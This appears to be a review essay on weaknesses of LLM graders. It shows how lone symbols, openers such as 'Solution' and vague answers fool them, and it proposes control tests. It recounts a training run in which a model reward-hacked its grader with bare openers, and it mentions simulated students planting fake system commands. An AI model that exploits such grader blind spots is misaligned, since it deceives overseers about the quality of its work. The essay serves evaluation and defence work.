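A grader can also reject empty replies by becoming too strict with short ones. The repaired grader and the version without the added examples each agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of the ordinary answers. In a later test on VerifyBench, a public set of answers with known verdicts, the repaired grader was 94.5% accurate and the other version 95.0%. On a harder version of the set, the repaired grader was ahead by about two points. These overall figures show no sign of a serious loss of accuracy, but they don't include the false rejection rate for short correct answers.

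The researchers automatically labeled all 20,000 first sentences NO, so any first sentence that stated the answer was mislabeled. This should be rare with step-by-step solutions, but anyone who uses the method for short factual questions should first remove sentences that contain the reference answer.

### Lone symbols and gibberish in mathematics

A second team found the same fault independently and got much lower rates for one of the same graders. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, submitted planted replies to 16 graders on 471 mathematics questions. Two kinds of reply in their test contain no answer: lone symbols, such as an opening brace, and gibberish. The table shows how often half of the graders accepted them:

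| Grader | Lone symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify 3B (trained for marking) | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At every size, the version of Qwen specialised in mathematics was much worse than the general one at grading mathematics questions, so being good at a subject doesn't guarantee that a model can grade it. Lone symbols fooled 14 of the 16 graders more often than gibberish did. General-Verifier was again an exception, and testing it with symbols alone would have underestimated how often it could be fooled by a factor of three.

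For these two kinds of reply, Huang and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe all the graders that write text before a verdict as highly vulnerable. Qwen2.5 72B accepted a lone symbol for about two of 471 questions, and the 14B version for about four.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, however, the same Qwen2.5 72B accepted lone punctuation marks for 77% to 87% of the questions in MATH. The difference between 0.4% and about 80% is far too large to be chance, and the most likely explanation is the prompts. The prompt that Huang and colleagues printed for general-purpose graders includes the reference and the reply but omits the question. It also includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as an example. They describe this prompt in connection with their main accuracy test, and they probably, though not certainly, used it for the planted replies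 too.

The Tencent team's figures support this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. On the open questions of NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The team recommends leaving the question out when a grader marks mathematics, but warns that graders often need it for open questions. For example, if the reference is a full sentence, a grader can't mark a reply of "yes" or "the second one" without seeing the question.

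A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's rate with another prompt. Testers should rerun the unrelated controls after every change to the prompt, even one that looks harmless.

Huang and colleagues also trained their own grader from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using about 20,000 examples of correct marking, none of them aimed at empty replies. On ordinary answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the trained grader recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But its false acceptance rate for lone symbols rose from 23.6% to 29.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that training made the grader more fragile, but its rate for gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, so the evidence on empty replies is mixed.

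The xVerify graders, which output a verdict without any reasoning, accepted almost none of these replies. Huang and colleagues recommend this type of grader, partly because there is no intermediate text for a reply to influence. But the general-purpose graders in the Tencent experiment also gave only a verdict, and many of them failed badly, so xVerify's training must also contribute to its resistance.

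### Long, hedged and contradictory answers

A model that doesn't know the answer can also write too much instead of too little. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether this pays. They took 3,565 questions from two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, removed the options, and had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answer them in four ways:

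- normally
- at greater length
- vaguely, with several possible answers, whenever the model was unsure
- with the correct answer first and a contradictory one later (for this version the model saw the options and the right answer)

Four graders, two of which had also written the answers, then compared each answer with the reference. The three manipulations mostly lowered the scores. When the graders gave yes-or-no verdicts on GPQA Diamond, the vague version changed a rejection to an acceptance on 0% to 9.4% of the questions, depending on the grader and the model that answered.

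When the graders instead gave a score from 0 to 1, between 13.0% and 48.9% of the vague answers scored higher than the normal ones. Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no verdicts are more robust. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because a rise of 0.1 on the finer scale counts as a success for the manipulation and falls in other answers' scores do not offset it. Average scores for vague answers changed little or fell, except for a few modest increases when Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers.

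The smallest grader, Gemma 2 2B, was the main exception. It gave some of the manipulated answers higher scores on GPQA Diamond, and the recorded scores on parts of that benchmark were perfect. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions, and it is not credible that GPT-4.1 mini or Qwen2.5 7B answered a whole group of them correctly. Most likely, Gemma accepted nearly everything or the script misread its output. Testing the grader on twenty wrong names and a few replies containing only a colon would have shown whether it was usable before it marked thousands of answers.

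A lower score is also weak evidence that the other graders were right. Nobody marked the rewritten answers by hand, and a model that tries to be vague may leave out the correct answer. In that case the grader should lower the score, and doing so doesn't show that it would reject a vague answer that looks right. An answer that gives the correct result and later contradicts it can't be labelled right or wrong with certainty unless the grading instruction covers the case.

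Khatore and colleagues conclude that comparing answers with a reference is generally robust to low-effort manipulation of the text, but they tested only three ways of adding words. They didn't test replies without content, so their result doesn't rule out graders that reject a rambling answer but accept a reply consisting only of a colon.

### Empty replies in pairwise grading

A grader that picks the better of two answers has an easier task, because it can compare the empty reply with a real answer. In pairwise tests by Zheng and others, plain constant replies won fewer than 1% of comparisons, while specially built ones won most. A pairwise grader will therefore probably pass a check that uses only "Yes" or "Sure", but passing is weak evidence that it would reject specially built replies.

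Identical pairs, in which neither answer can be better, test something different. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, the graders that passed these tests missed the thresholds for usefulness. Other configurations met those thresholds, but their results on identical pairs were not good enough to show a low error rate, so neither test can replace the other.

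## Why graders accept unrelated replies

The reference answer to the arithmetic question about Ali's money is 71. A grader that accepts the reply "50" has compared two numbers badly. That can't explain why a grader would accept the reply "Solution", which contains no number to compare with 71. Either the grader compared two other things, or its verdict didn't come from a comparison.

A grader can have one of these faults without the other. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, accepted empty replies far more often than ordinary wrong answers. The two faults probably also need different fixes. Training on near misses should help a grader that confuses 50 with 71, but there is no obvious reason it would help one that accepts "Solution".

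### Four explanations and what they predict

Thakur and colleagues guess that an unrelated reply confuses the grader about what to mark. In the simplest version of this guess, the grader marks the reference answer instead of the reply, and gives the verdict "correct" because the reference is right.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that large graders solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the reply. As in the guess by Thakur and colleagues, the grader would be judging the reference instead of the reply. But this can happen only on questions the grader can solve, while their guess requires only that the reference look right to the grader.

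A simpler possible explanation is that the grader defaults to "correct" when it is uncertain, which is what leniency means in the two-parameter model. The grader may also treat an opening line as an answer. Many good answers begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step," and a grader may give credit for the solution that usually follows, even when it is missing.

| Explanation | Replies it should accept | With a false reference | With the question removed |
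|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the reference | Any reply without an answer | Fewer, if the reference looks wrong | Fewer, if the reference means little by itself |
| Solves the question | Any reply without an answer, but only on questions it can solve | Almost none | Almost none |
| Says "correct" when unsure | Any reply that leaves it unsure | About as many | About as many |
| Mistakes an opener for an answer | Openers, but not punctuation | About as many | About as many |

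Graders may also accept "Yes" and "Sure" because both words express agreement. A grader might take "Yes" as a comment on the reference, or the word might make "correct" a more likely output. Submitting "No" to the same questions would be an easy check, but Thakur and colleagues didn't include it among their dummy replies.

### Small, medium and large Qwen models

The most detailed evidence on model size comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The researchers gave the ten empty replies to seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. On all five question sets, false acceptance rose, fell and rose again as the models got larger. The researchers plotted most of these rates without printing them, but they did print each model's agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. The last column gives their conjecture for each size:

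| Parameters | False acceptance | Agreement with GPT-4o | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest | 56% | Matches text literally and says NO to any obvious difference |
| 1.5B and 3B | Much higher | 91% and 91% | Matches loosely, on shared units, symbols or synonyms |
| 7B and 14B | Low (12.6% for 7B) | 92% and 96% | Compares precisely and stays cautious |
| 32B and 72B | High again (66.8% for 72B) | 95% and 95% | Solves the question and checks the reference |

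The researchers call these mechanisms hypotheses, and some fit the data poorly. The smallest model might not be matching text. If it output NO for almost everything, it would also accept few empty replies and often disagree with GPT-4o. Correct controls copied verbatim from the reference would settle this, because a literal matcher should accept them and a grader that nearly always outputs NO should reject them.

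Loose matching also poorly explains why a grader would accept a colon, which shares no units or synonyms with a reference such as 71. The explanation would be more plausible if the 1.5B and 3B models accepted mainly words and phrases, but the plots average all ten replies, so they don't show which ones these models accepted.

The researchers report that they sometimes observed self-solving in the largest models, but they don't say how often. Their main test wouldn't have revealed it because the graders printed only YES or NO, without showing any working.

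The published acceptance rates allow a rough test of self-solving. If a grader accepts "Solution" only after solving the question, it can't accept that reply more often than it solves questions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME competition problems. I find it hard to believe that it solved that many before writing a word, unless it had memorised the answers from past exams. The evidence is even clearer for Llama-3 8B, which accepted 79% of empty replies on school arithmetic and 82% on AIME, although it must be able to solve far fewer AIME problems than arithmetic ones.

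Other graders fit the prediction that harder questions produce fewer false acceptances. Qwen2.5 72B's average false acceptance rate was 54.0% on AIME, well below its rate on school arithmetic, and GPT-4o's average was also much lower on AIME. But this doesn't prove that they solved any of the questions, because the right answer to an easy question may also be easier to recognise.

Removing the question from the prompt provides better evidence. The revised version of *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that this almost eliminated Qwen2.5 72B's false acceptances on mathematics but not on open questions. The mathematics results don't fit a grader that marks replies "correct" when unsure, because it should be at least as unsure about a reply of just a colon when it can't see the question. Self-solving doesn't explain the remaining false acceptances on open questions, since the grader had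 no question to solve.

Both results fit fairly well with the guess that the grader marks the reference instead of the reply. Without the question, the grader can't tell whether a bare "71" is right, but a full sentence about physics can still look right. However, removing the question also shortens the prompt and reduces the task to comparing two texts, which may help for reasons that have nothing to do with this guess.

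### Do openers get special treatment?

GPT-4o's results give some support to the idea that graders mistake openers for answers. The researchers behind *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* searched about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for phrases similar in meaning to three of their openers. For each opener, they picked two of the five closest matches at random and submitted them to GPT-4o. Averaged over the five question sets, the acceptance rates were:

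| Original opener | Similar phrase | Accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | "Let's do this step by step." | 32.4% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | "Let me solve it step by step." | 28.3% |
| "Solution" | "Solution:" | 25.4% |
| "Solution" | "The solution" | 7.0% |
| "Thought process:" | "mental process" | 7.6% |
| "Thought process:" | "Thought experiment" | 6.4% |

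GPT-4o accepted the three phrases that could easily begin a worked answer at least three times as often as the other three. "Solution:" and "The solution" contain the same noun, but only "Solution:" looks like a heading. The researchers use these results to show that new empty replies are easy to find. The pattern also suggests that GPT-4o responds to the form of an answer, although the evidence is limited to six phrases and one grader.

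Openers can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B also accepted many blanks and lone punctuation marks, which don't begin anything.

### Grading without a reference

If a grader accepts a colon as an answer because it is marking the reference instead of the reply, it should stop doing so when the reference is removed. None of the works discussed here has tested this with empty replies, but several have removed the reference while grading real answers. Their results show how graders behave without a reference to compare against.

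According to *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), such a grader has to solve the question again, since it has no other source of the right answer. The paper assumes that when the grader gets the answer wrong, its errors spread evenly over the other possible answers. Suppose that the grader solves a share c of the questions, each question has k possible answers, and the grader accepts a reply only if it matches its own answer. Then:

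- share of right answers accepted = c
- share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1)

If a grader solves 70% of four-option questions, this gives acceptance rates of 70% for correct replies and 10% for wrong ones. With free text, k is enormous and the second rate falls almost to zero. A grader that worked this way would be too strict, and it would certainly reject a colon, which never matches its own answer. Self-solving can therefore explain the acceptance of a colon only if the grader compares its solution with the reference instead of the reply.

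Some graders are too strict without a reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had LLM graders mark 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials. Without the reference, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify statistics drawn from a particular collection of papers.

But others are too generous. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) first tested how much graders knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Across three languages, graders tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that was the most extreme figure and may not be typical. On a subset that people had marked, the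 changes generally brought the graders closer to the human verdicts.

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend checking a grader on a sample with reference answers before using it without them. This seems sensible, and unrelated replies would be easy to add to the sample as controls. Their result is also evidence against pure self-solving, which predicts very few false acceptances in free text. Graders apparently often accept an answer that sounds right when they can't solve the question.

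*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found generous ratings when it tested 12 graders on 5,000 prompts. It attributes them to most responses seeming strong when the grader sees them alone. That is believable for a fluent paragraph, but not for a reply that is only a colon. The paper is therefore good evidence that graders give fluent answers too much credit, but weak evidence that they say "correct" whenever they are unsure.

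AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, provides stronger evidence that graders accept replies by default. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and the same models then judged whether the feedback was valid. Most accepted nearly all the valid feedback and rejected little of the invalid feedback. However, even the invalid feedback was on topic, unlike a reply of "Sure" to a trivia question.

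References usually help graders reject false claims. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three graders checked claims with planted errors. Without a reference, all three accepted the same false claim in 10 of 190 cases. With trusted references, this happened in none of the 190 cases, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on 500 question-and-answer pairs. It rose from 0.645 with neither the reference answer nor background information to 0.919 with the reference answer. The paper notes that part of this gain is mechanical, since the correct answers repeat the reference. In the same study, giving graders a reference summary sometimes led them to mark correct sentences as errors. A reference summary is only one of many good summaries, so a sentence that differs from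 it may still be right.

### Graders that overrule the reference

The swapped-reference experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* tests whether graders follow a reference even when there is reason to doubt it. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a false one. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that fitted the question. For a question about a goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap was Joyce John II, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

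They then generated one sentence with the original answer and one with the false answer, and had 13 graders mark both sentences against each reference. A grader that follows the reference should accept the sentence that matches it and reject the other. People reviewed all the swaps and sentences.

The researchers wanted every false reference to conflict with what the graders believed. (The main text describes the filter as keeping questions where the graders' own answers disagree with the *original* reference, which would defeat the purpose. A footnote says they kept only false references that all 13 graders had identified as incorrect, which is presumably what they did.)

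Accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Grader | Random swap: original → false reference | Plausible swap: original → false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
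| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy of 36.2% is worse than rejecting every sentence. That would score 50%, because half of the sentences should be rejected. The model must therefore have accepted at least 27.6% of the sentences that gave the original answer, even though the reference in the prompt contradicted them. The researchers report that graders also often rejected sentences that matched the false reference, and that accuracy fell the most for this pairing.

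They attribute these failures to the grader's prior knowledge. The gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared when they chose a false reference that matched the grader's mistaken belief. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a grader should have weaker beliefs. Both results are good evidence that graders ignore the reference more when they already hold a firm belief.

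A further test, based on popularity, is less convincing. Graders were less likely to follow the false reference when it named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. The researchers suggest that graders have stronger associations with famous names. But a name's popularity doesn't measure a grader's knowledge of the question. Almost any grader can rule out Elizabeth II as a goalkeeper, while an unfamiliar name might belong to one.

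The claim that the failure persists in stronger models is also only partly true. Size alone didn't help, and some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost much less than the ordinary one. Prompting a model to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. With GPT-4o on SciQ, it increased the loss under random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while a more direct instruction reduced the loss to 34.1.

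Graders do follow false references when they haven't learned the answer in training. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) had four graders check tool-call arguments, which are the values an AI agent passes to a piece of software. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference text with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, acceptance of the correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of the wrong ones rose by 20 to 58. On a third, one grader's verdicts on correct values barely changed. The right value in a tool call depends on the particular conversation, so the grader can't have learned it in training. This probably explains most of the contrast with the science questions, although the graders and prompts also differ.

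These experiments provide evidence that many graders check the reference against their prior knowledge, as two of the explanations require. When a reply contains no answer to mark, such a grader might report the result of that check instead. This is still a conjecture, because none of the experiments included a reply without an answer.

### Marking the same reply twice

A false reference can also help a tester detect bad verdicts on individual replies. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) has the grader first mark a reply against the true reference. If the grader accepts the reply, it marks it again against a deliberately false reference. For example, if the question asks for Nana Mouskouri's backing group, the true reference is "The Athenians" and the false one might be "Penguin".

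A right answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If the grader accepts both times, the reference made no difference to the verdict, so the acceptance is no evidence that the reply is right. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of a "blind attack", a reply that the grader accepts even though its writer didn't know the answer. The check needs no human marking and only one extra verdict per accepted reply.

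They tested the method on 600 questions with right answers, plausible wrong answers and reworded copies of the question, which are a close relative of the echo control. The table shows counts out of 600 for five of their seven graders:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Reworded questions accepted | Reworded questions flagged as attacks | Right answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
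| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 371 | 243 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 502 | 523 | 451 | 375 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 | 481 | 466 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 575 | 571 | 19 |
| o1 | 5 | 599 | 598 | 0 |

As a grader, o1 accepted 5 wrong answers but 599 reworded questions. In the trivia experiment, however, graders handled a repeated question well. The prompt almost certainly explains the difference. Liu and colleagues told the grader to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. The stronger models may have accepted more of these replies because they followed the instruction more faithfully.

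The second prompt tells the grader to output 1 even if the input only rephrases the question. This makes detection easy for a model that obeys, so the near-perfect results for o1 and GPT-4o don't show how well the method would work with a normal grading prompt. Llama-3.1 8B accepted almost everything, so it flagged most of the right answers as attacks.

Even with a better prompt, the method can miss a grader that marks the reference instead of the reply. Such a grader will accept "Solution" when the reference is "The Athenians" and reject it when the reference is "Penguin". Under the decision rule used by Liu and colleagues, "Solution" then counts as a correct answer. Acceptance both times is therefore a useful warning, but a change of verdict doesn't prove that the grader read the reply.

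The swapped-reference results also suggest the opposite error, in which the method flags an honest reply as an attack. This may happen when a grader relies on its own knowledge and accepts a correct answer with both the true and the false reference. Liu and colleagues probably limited this error by telling the grader that the false reference was "absolutely and unquestionably" the only correct answer. They also suggest combining verdicts from several false references, but that is meant for cases where a false reference happens to overlap with the true one. It wouldn't help with a grader that checks every reference against its own knowledge.

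### A two-by-two test

The blind spot can be turned to advantage. If a grader accepts "Solution", the tester can learn a good deal about why by checking whether a false reference changes the verdict. The full test combines two replies with two references. For the question about Ali, a suitable false reference is 121, the result of adding all of Leila's $100 instead of half. The right verdicts are:

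| Reply | True reference: 71 | False reference: 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Real: "Ali has $71." | correct | incorrect |
| Unrelated: "Solution" | incorrect | incorrect |

The verdicts on the real reply show whether the grader follows the reference at all. Only the reference should change between the two columns, so the prompt has to stay the same. Assuming that the grader accepts the real reply under the true reference, the other three verdicts suggest the following:

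| Real reply, false reference | Unrelated reply, true reference | Unrelated reply, false reference | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | rejected | rejected | No fault on these replies |
| rejected | accepted | rejected | Marks the reference, or solves the question and checks the reference |
| rejected | accepted | accepted | Says "correct" when unsure, or mistakes an opener for an answer |
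| accepted | rejected | rejected | Trusts its own knowledge over the reference, but does read the reply |
| accepted | accepted | rejected | Judges whichever answer it finds by its own knowledge |
| accepted | accepted | accepted | Says "correct" regardless of the input, or the parser is broken |

Two rows still fit more than one explanation. To help distinguish marking the reference from self-solving, the tester can first ask the grader each question and note which ones it answers correctly. A self-solver should accept "Solution" mainly on those questions. A grader that only checks whether the reference looks right should also accept "Solution" on questions it can't answer, even when the reference is false but plausible.

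A grader may accept unrelated replies by default, or it may accept only those that look like the opening of an answer. To find out which, the tester can repeat the unrelated-reply test with a colon as the reply, and again with a phrase such as "mental process". If the grader accepts these openers but rejects other unrelated replies, it probably isn't accepting replies by default.

Real results will be mixed, so acceptance rates matter more than single verdicts. Suppose a grader accepts the reply "Solution" on 240 of 400 questions with the true reference and on 80 with the false one. Acceptance has fallen from 60% to 20%. If 170 verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect" and 10 changed the other way, this 40-point drop has a margin of error of about 5 points. Most of the false acceptances then depended on the reference being true, which favours the explanations in which the grader checks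 it. The acceptances on the other 20% of questions need another explanation, such as that the grader accepts by default or didn't recognise the false reference as false.

The choice of false reference affects the result. An absurd one, such as "Penguin" for a sum of money, could make the grader treat the whole prompt as unreliable and reject replies it would normally accept. The grader would then appear to be comparing replies with the reference, even if it usually defaults to "correct" when unsure. Plausible false references reduce this risk. It also helps to add a reply that answers the question and matches the false reference, such as "Ali has $121," because a grader that rejects it isn't following the reference.

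None of the works discussed here runs the two-by-two test cleanly, but several cover part of it. *Judging Against the Reference* covers the row with real replies, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tests unrelated replies under true references. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, also uses only true references. For each case, its graders mark the reference solution, another case's solution and an answer that repeats the facts. The other case's solution would be a particularly good unrelated reply because it is long and fluent and looks like a proper answer.

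Liu and colleagues come closest, since they marked both real answers and reworded questions under true and false references. But their two prompts differ in more than the reference, and both tell the grader to accept text that aligns with the question. Liu and colleagues also ignore the second verdict whenever the grader rejects a reply the first time, so their counts don't give the full acceptance rate under the false reference. A test without these problems would take 1,600 verdicts per grader for 400 questions, the same number as the original test with four dummy models.

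## Control answers and grader failures in running systems

The two-by-two test helps someone who already suspects a grader, but people often become suspicious only after something has gone wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, reports that its Tencent team became suspicious when one of its training runs collapsed. Outside dedicated grader experiments, the main evidence comes from that run, some university exams and several benchmarks for AI agents. Most of it is single cases reported by the people who built the system, and none of the reports compares projects with and without control answers. The reports can show that a fault happens in real work and that a particular check finds it, but not how common the fault is.

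### A training run that collapsed

The Tencent team was training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5 72B as the grader. The software gave each of the model's answers a reward of 1 if the grader's verdict was YES and 0 if it was NO, then adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely.

Early in the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The model also drifted farther from its starting version than in a normal run. The researchers read the replies and found that many were only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader had consistently accepted them.

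A model can end up like this by chance. During training it picks its words partly at random, so it occasionally stops after the opening line. If the grader accepts that, the reply earns the same reward as a full correct solution, and the next update makes it slightly more likely. The opener also has an advantage over real solutions because it fits every question. Each reward for "Solution" makes that reply more likely on all of them, while a reward for a correct solution to a problem about donations does little for a problem about triangles.

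A simplified calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of reply by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Bare openers start as one reply in a thousand, and the grader accepts 67% of them, about the average rate the team later measured for this grader on empty replies. It accepts 40% of ordinary attempts, and all the ones it accepts are correct.

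| Round | Share of bare openers | Replies the grader accepts | Replies that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 44.0% | 34.1% |
| 15 | 69.6% | 58.8% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 66.1% | 1.3% |

In real training, the ordinary attempts would also improve and the updates would be less regular. But people usually watch the third column during a run, and here it rises while the model becomes useless. The Tencent researchers noticed the problem from the length of the replies.

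By this arithmetic, openers spread only if the grader accepts them more often than it accepts real attempts. A false acceptance rate of 5% would be harmless on questions the model usually gets right, but on questions it almost never solves, an opener that passes 5% of the time still earns more reward on average than a real attempt. A low average false acceptance rate therefore doesn't guarantee that openers won't spread.

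The same reasoning probably explains why the replies got so short. This grader rejected most ordinary wrong answers, so a model could avoid the risk of giving a wrong number by stopping after "Solution".

### What a check before training could have caught

Twenty verdicts would probably have been enough to expose the fault. If a grader accepts "Solution" two-thirds of the time, the chance that it rejects the reply on all 20 questions is about one in 3.5 billion. The tester wouldn't have needed to guess the exact phrase either, because this grader also accepted blanks and lone punctuation marks. This assumes that the grader behaved the same way with the prompt used in training as with the one used in the later tests.

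Passing such a check would have been less informative, because a training run produces far more varied replies than a tester can think of. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check during training with the model's own replies. The tester takes a batch of recent replies, pairs each with a different question and its reference, and has the grader mark them again. Nearly all of the verdicts should be "incorrect". If the acceptance rate climbs, the model has found a reply that the grader accepts for any question, however the reply is worded.

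### Simulated students in a chat-based exam

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam in which University of Illinois students type their answers to an AI interviewer. A second model, hidden from the student, compares the conversation with a rubric, decides the grade and tells the interviewer what to ask next. Both models are GPT-5.2. The possible grades are excellent, satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory.

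A fixed text is a poor control for such a system, because what a student writes depends on what the interviewer has just asked. Challen and Zilles therefore had another model, GPT-4o, play 11 students. Five were honest and should get grades that matched their knowledge, including one who knew everything but revealed it gradually. The other six knew nothing and tried to get credit anyway. One demanded the answers and repeated them back, one invented facts, and one planted fake system commands in its messages. The remaining three gave terse replies, changed the subject or tried psychological pressure. All six should get "unsatisfactory", as should one of the honest students. A grader that failed everybody would have been right about seven of the 11, so the stronger honest students were essential to the test.

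The labels were unreliable at first because a language model playing a clueless student in a conversation about the Turing test could accidentally show real knowledge from its training. Challen and Zilles avoided this by inventing the Korvath Procedure, a fictional method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, so the simulated students had only the information about it in their prompts.

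Using a fictional topic is a clever way to keep a wrong control answer wrong. However, some graders overrule the reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and a test on the fictional Korvath Procedure can't reveal this fault because no grader has learned anything about the procedure.

The final version passed all 619 automated checks. Many of these checks concern the conversation, such as whether the interviewer gave away an answer or let the student change the subject, and there were only 11 final grades. The perfect result also doesn't measure the error rate, because Challen and Zilles revised the system until the simulated students got the right grades.

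The checks proved most useful in the middle of the semester. The system had been ending conversations once a student had met most of the criteria, so good students never got the questions they needed for the top grade. Challen and Zilles changed the stopping rule, then reran the simulated students. They found that the change had unintentionally given the weaker honest students wrong grades, and they fixed the problem before the new version reached the class. A smaller test with one perfect student and one silent student might well have missed the error, because it affected the students in between.

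Even so, testing with the 11 simulated students didn't reveal a more important fault, which was that the live system graded too leniently. The class had only 11 enrolled students, who made 41 voluntary attempts, and nobody reviewed the transcripts until the semester was over. Challen and Zilles then had Claude Fable 5 grade the transcripts again. Its grades exactly matched the originals in 35% of cases, and it gave "excellent" twice, compared with 20 times in the live system. GPT-5.2 was also harsher when it read the finished transcripts, so the difference came mainly from grading turn by turn during the conversation.

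The rubric allows full credit only for knowledge that the student volunteers, but the live system often gave it for facts that the interviewer had drawn out with detailed questions. To reproduce this, Challen and Zilles added a student who knows everything, volunteers nothing and gives one fact per question. This student should get "satisfactory" at most, but the live system gave "excellent". When the student was terse, terms from the reference material had leaked into the hidden model's guidance, and the interviewer passed them on.

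The audit doesn't settle which grades were right, because the two researchers marked ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on only six. But the simulated student's grade was wrong by the system's own rules, and that case became a permanent control. As general practice, Challen and Zilles recommend rerunning the simulated students before any change to a prompt, auditing real attempts from time to time, and turning each fault into a new simulated student.

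### A harsh instruction and two computer-science exams

An exam grader can also fail by giving too little credit. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark real exam papers from KAUST, a Saudi university. Two people had already marked every paper, so this was an experiment rather than a record of a grader in use.

The first exam, on computer vision, had 570 students and a maximum of 35 points. With a neutral prompt, 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) differed from the human average by 2.9 to 7.5 points. The two human markers differed by 2.6 points on average.

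The researchers then told the grader to be harsh, to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for flawed work, and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor could easily write similar instructions. For 14 of the 17 models, the average error rose to 8 points or more. Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave practically every student zero, with an average of 0.00 points out of 35.

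An accuracy test with the neutral prompt did not reveal this. GLM-4 32B, one of the best open-weight graders under the neutral prompt, had an error of 9.7 points under the harsh one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 also became stricter, but much less so. GPT-5.5's error, for example, rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points.

The obvious control is the reference solution, submitted as if a student had written it. It should get full marks. The two models that gave everyone zero gave zero even to the best students, so they would probably have failed this check, although an exact copy of a solution already in the prompt is the easiest answer to grade. The grader never runs the code, so it can't verify that a student's program works. The tester knows that the reference solution runs, so rejecting it as broken is a clear grading error.

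But a grader that forbids partial credit could give the reference solution full marks and everything else zero. To catch that, the tester needs damaged copies with a known loss of marks. Habibullah and colleagues sorted 19 harsh runs into three patterns, and each suggests a different control:

| Pattern under the harsh prompt | Runs | Control that would probably expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives zero for whole papers | 5 | The full reference solution |
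| Gives zero for one question but marks the others | 5 | The reference solution with one small part missing from each question |
| Marks nearly everyone down | 9 | The reference solution with one rubric item missing, which should lose only that item's points |

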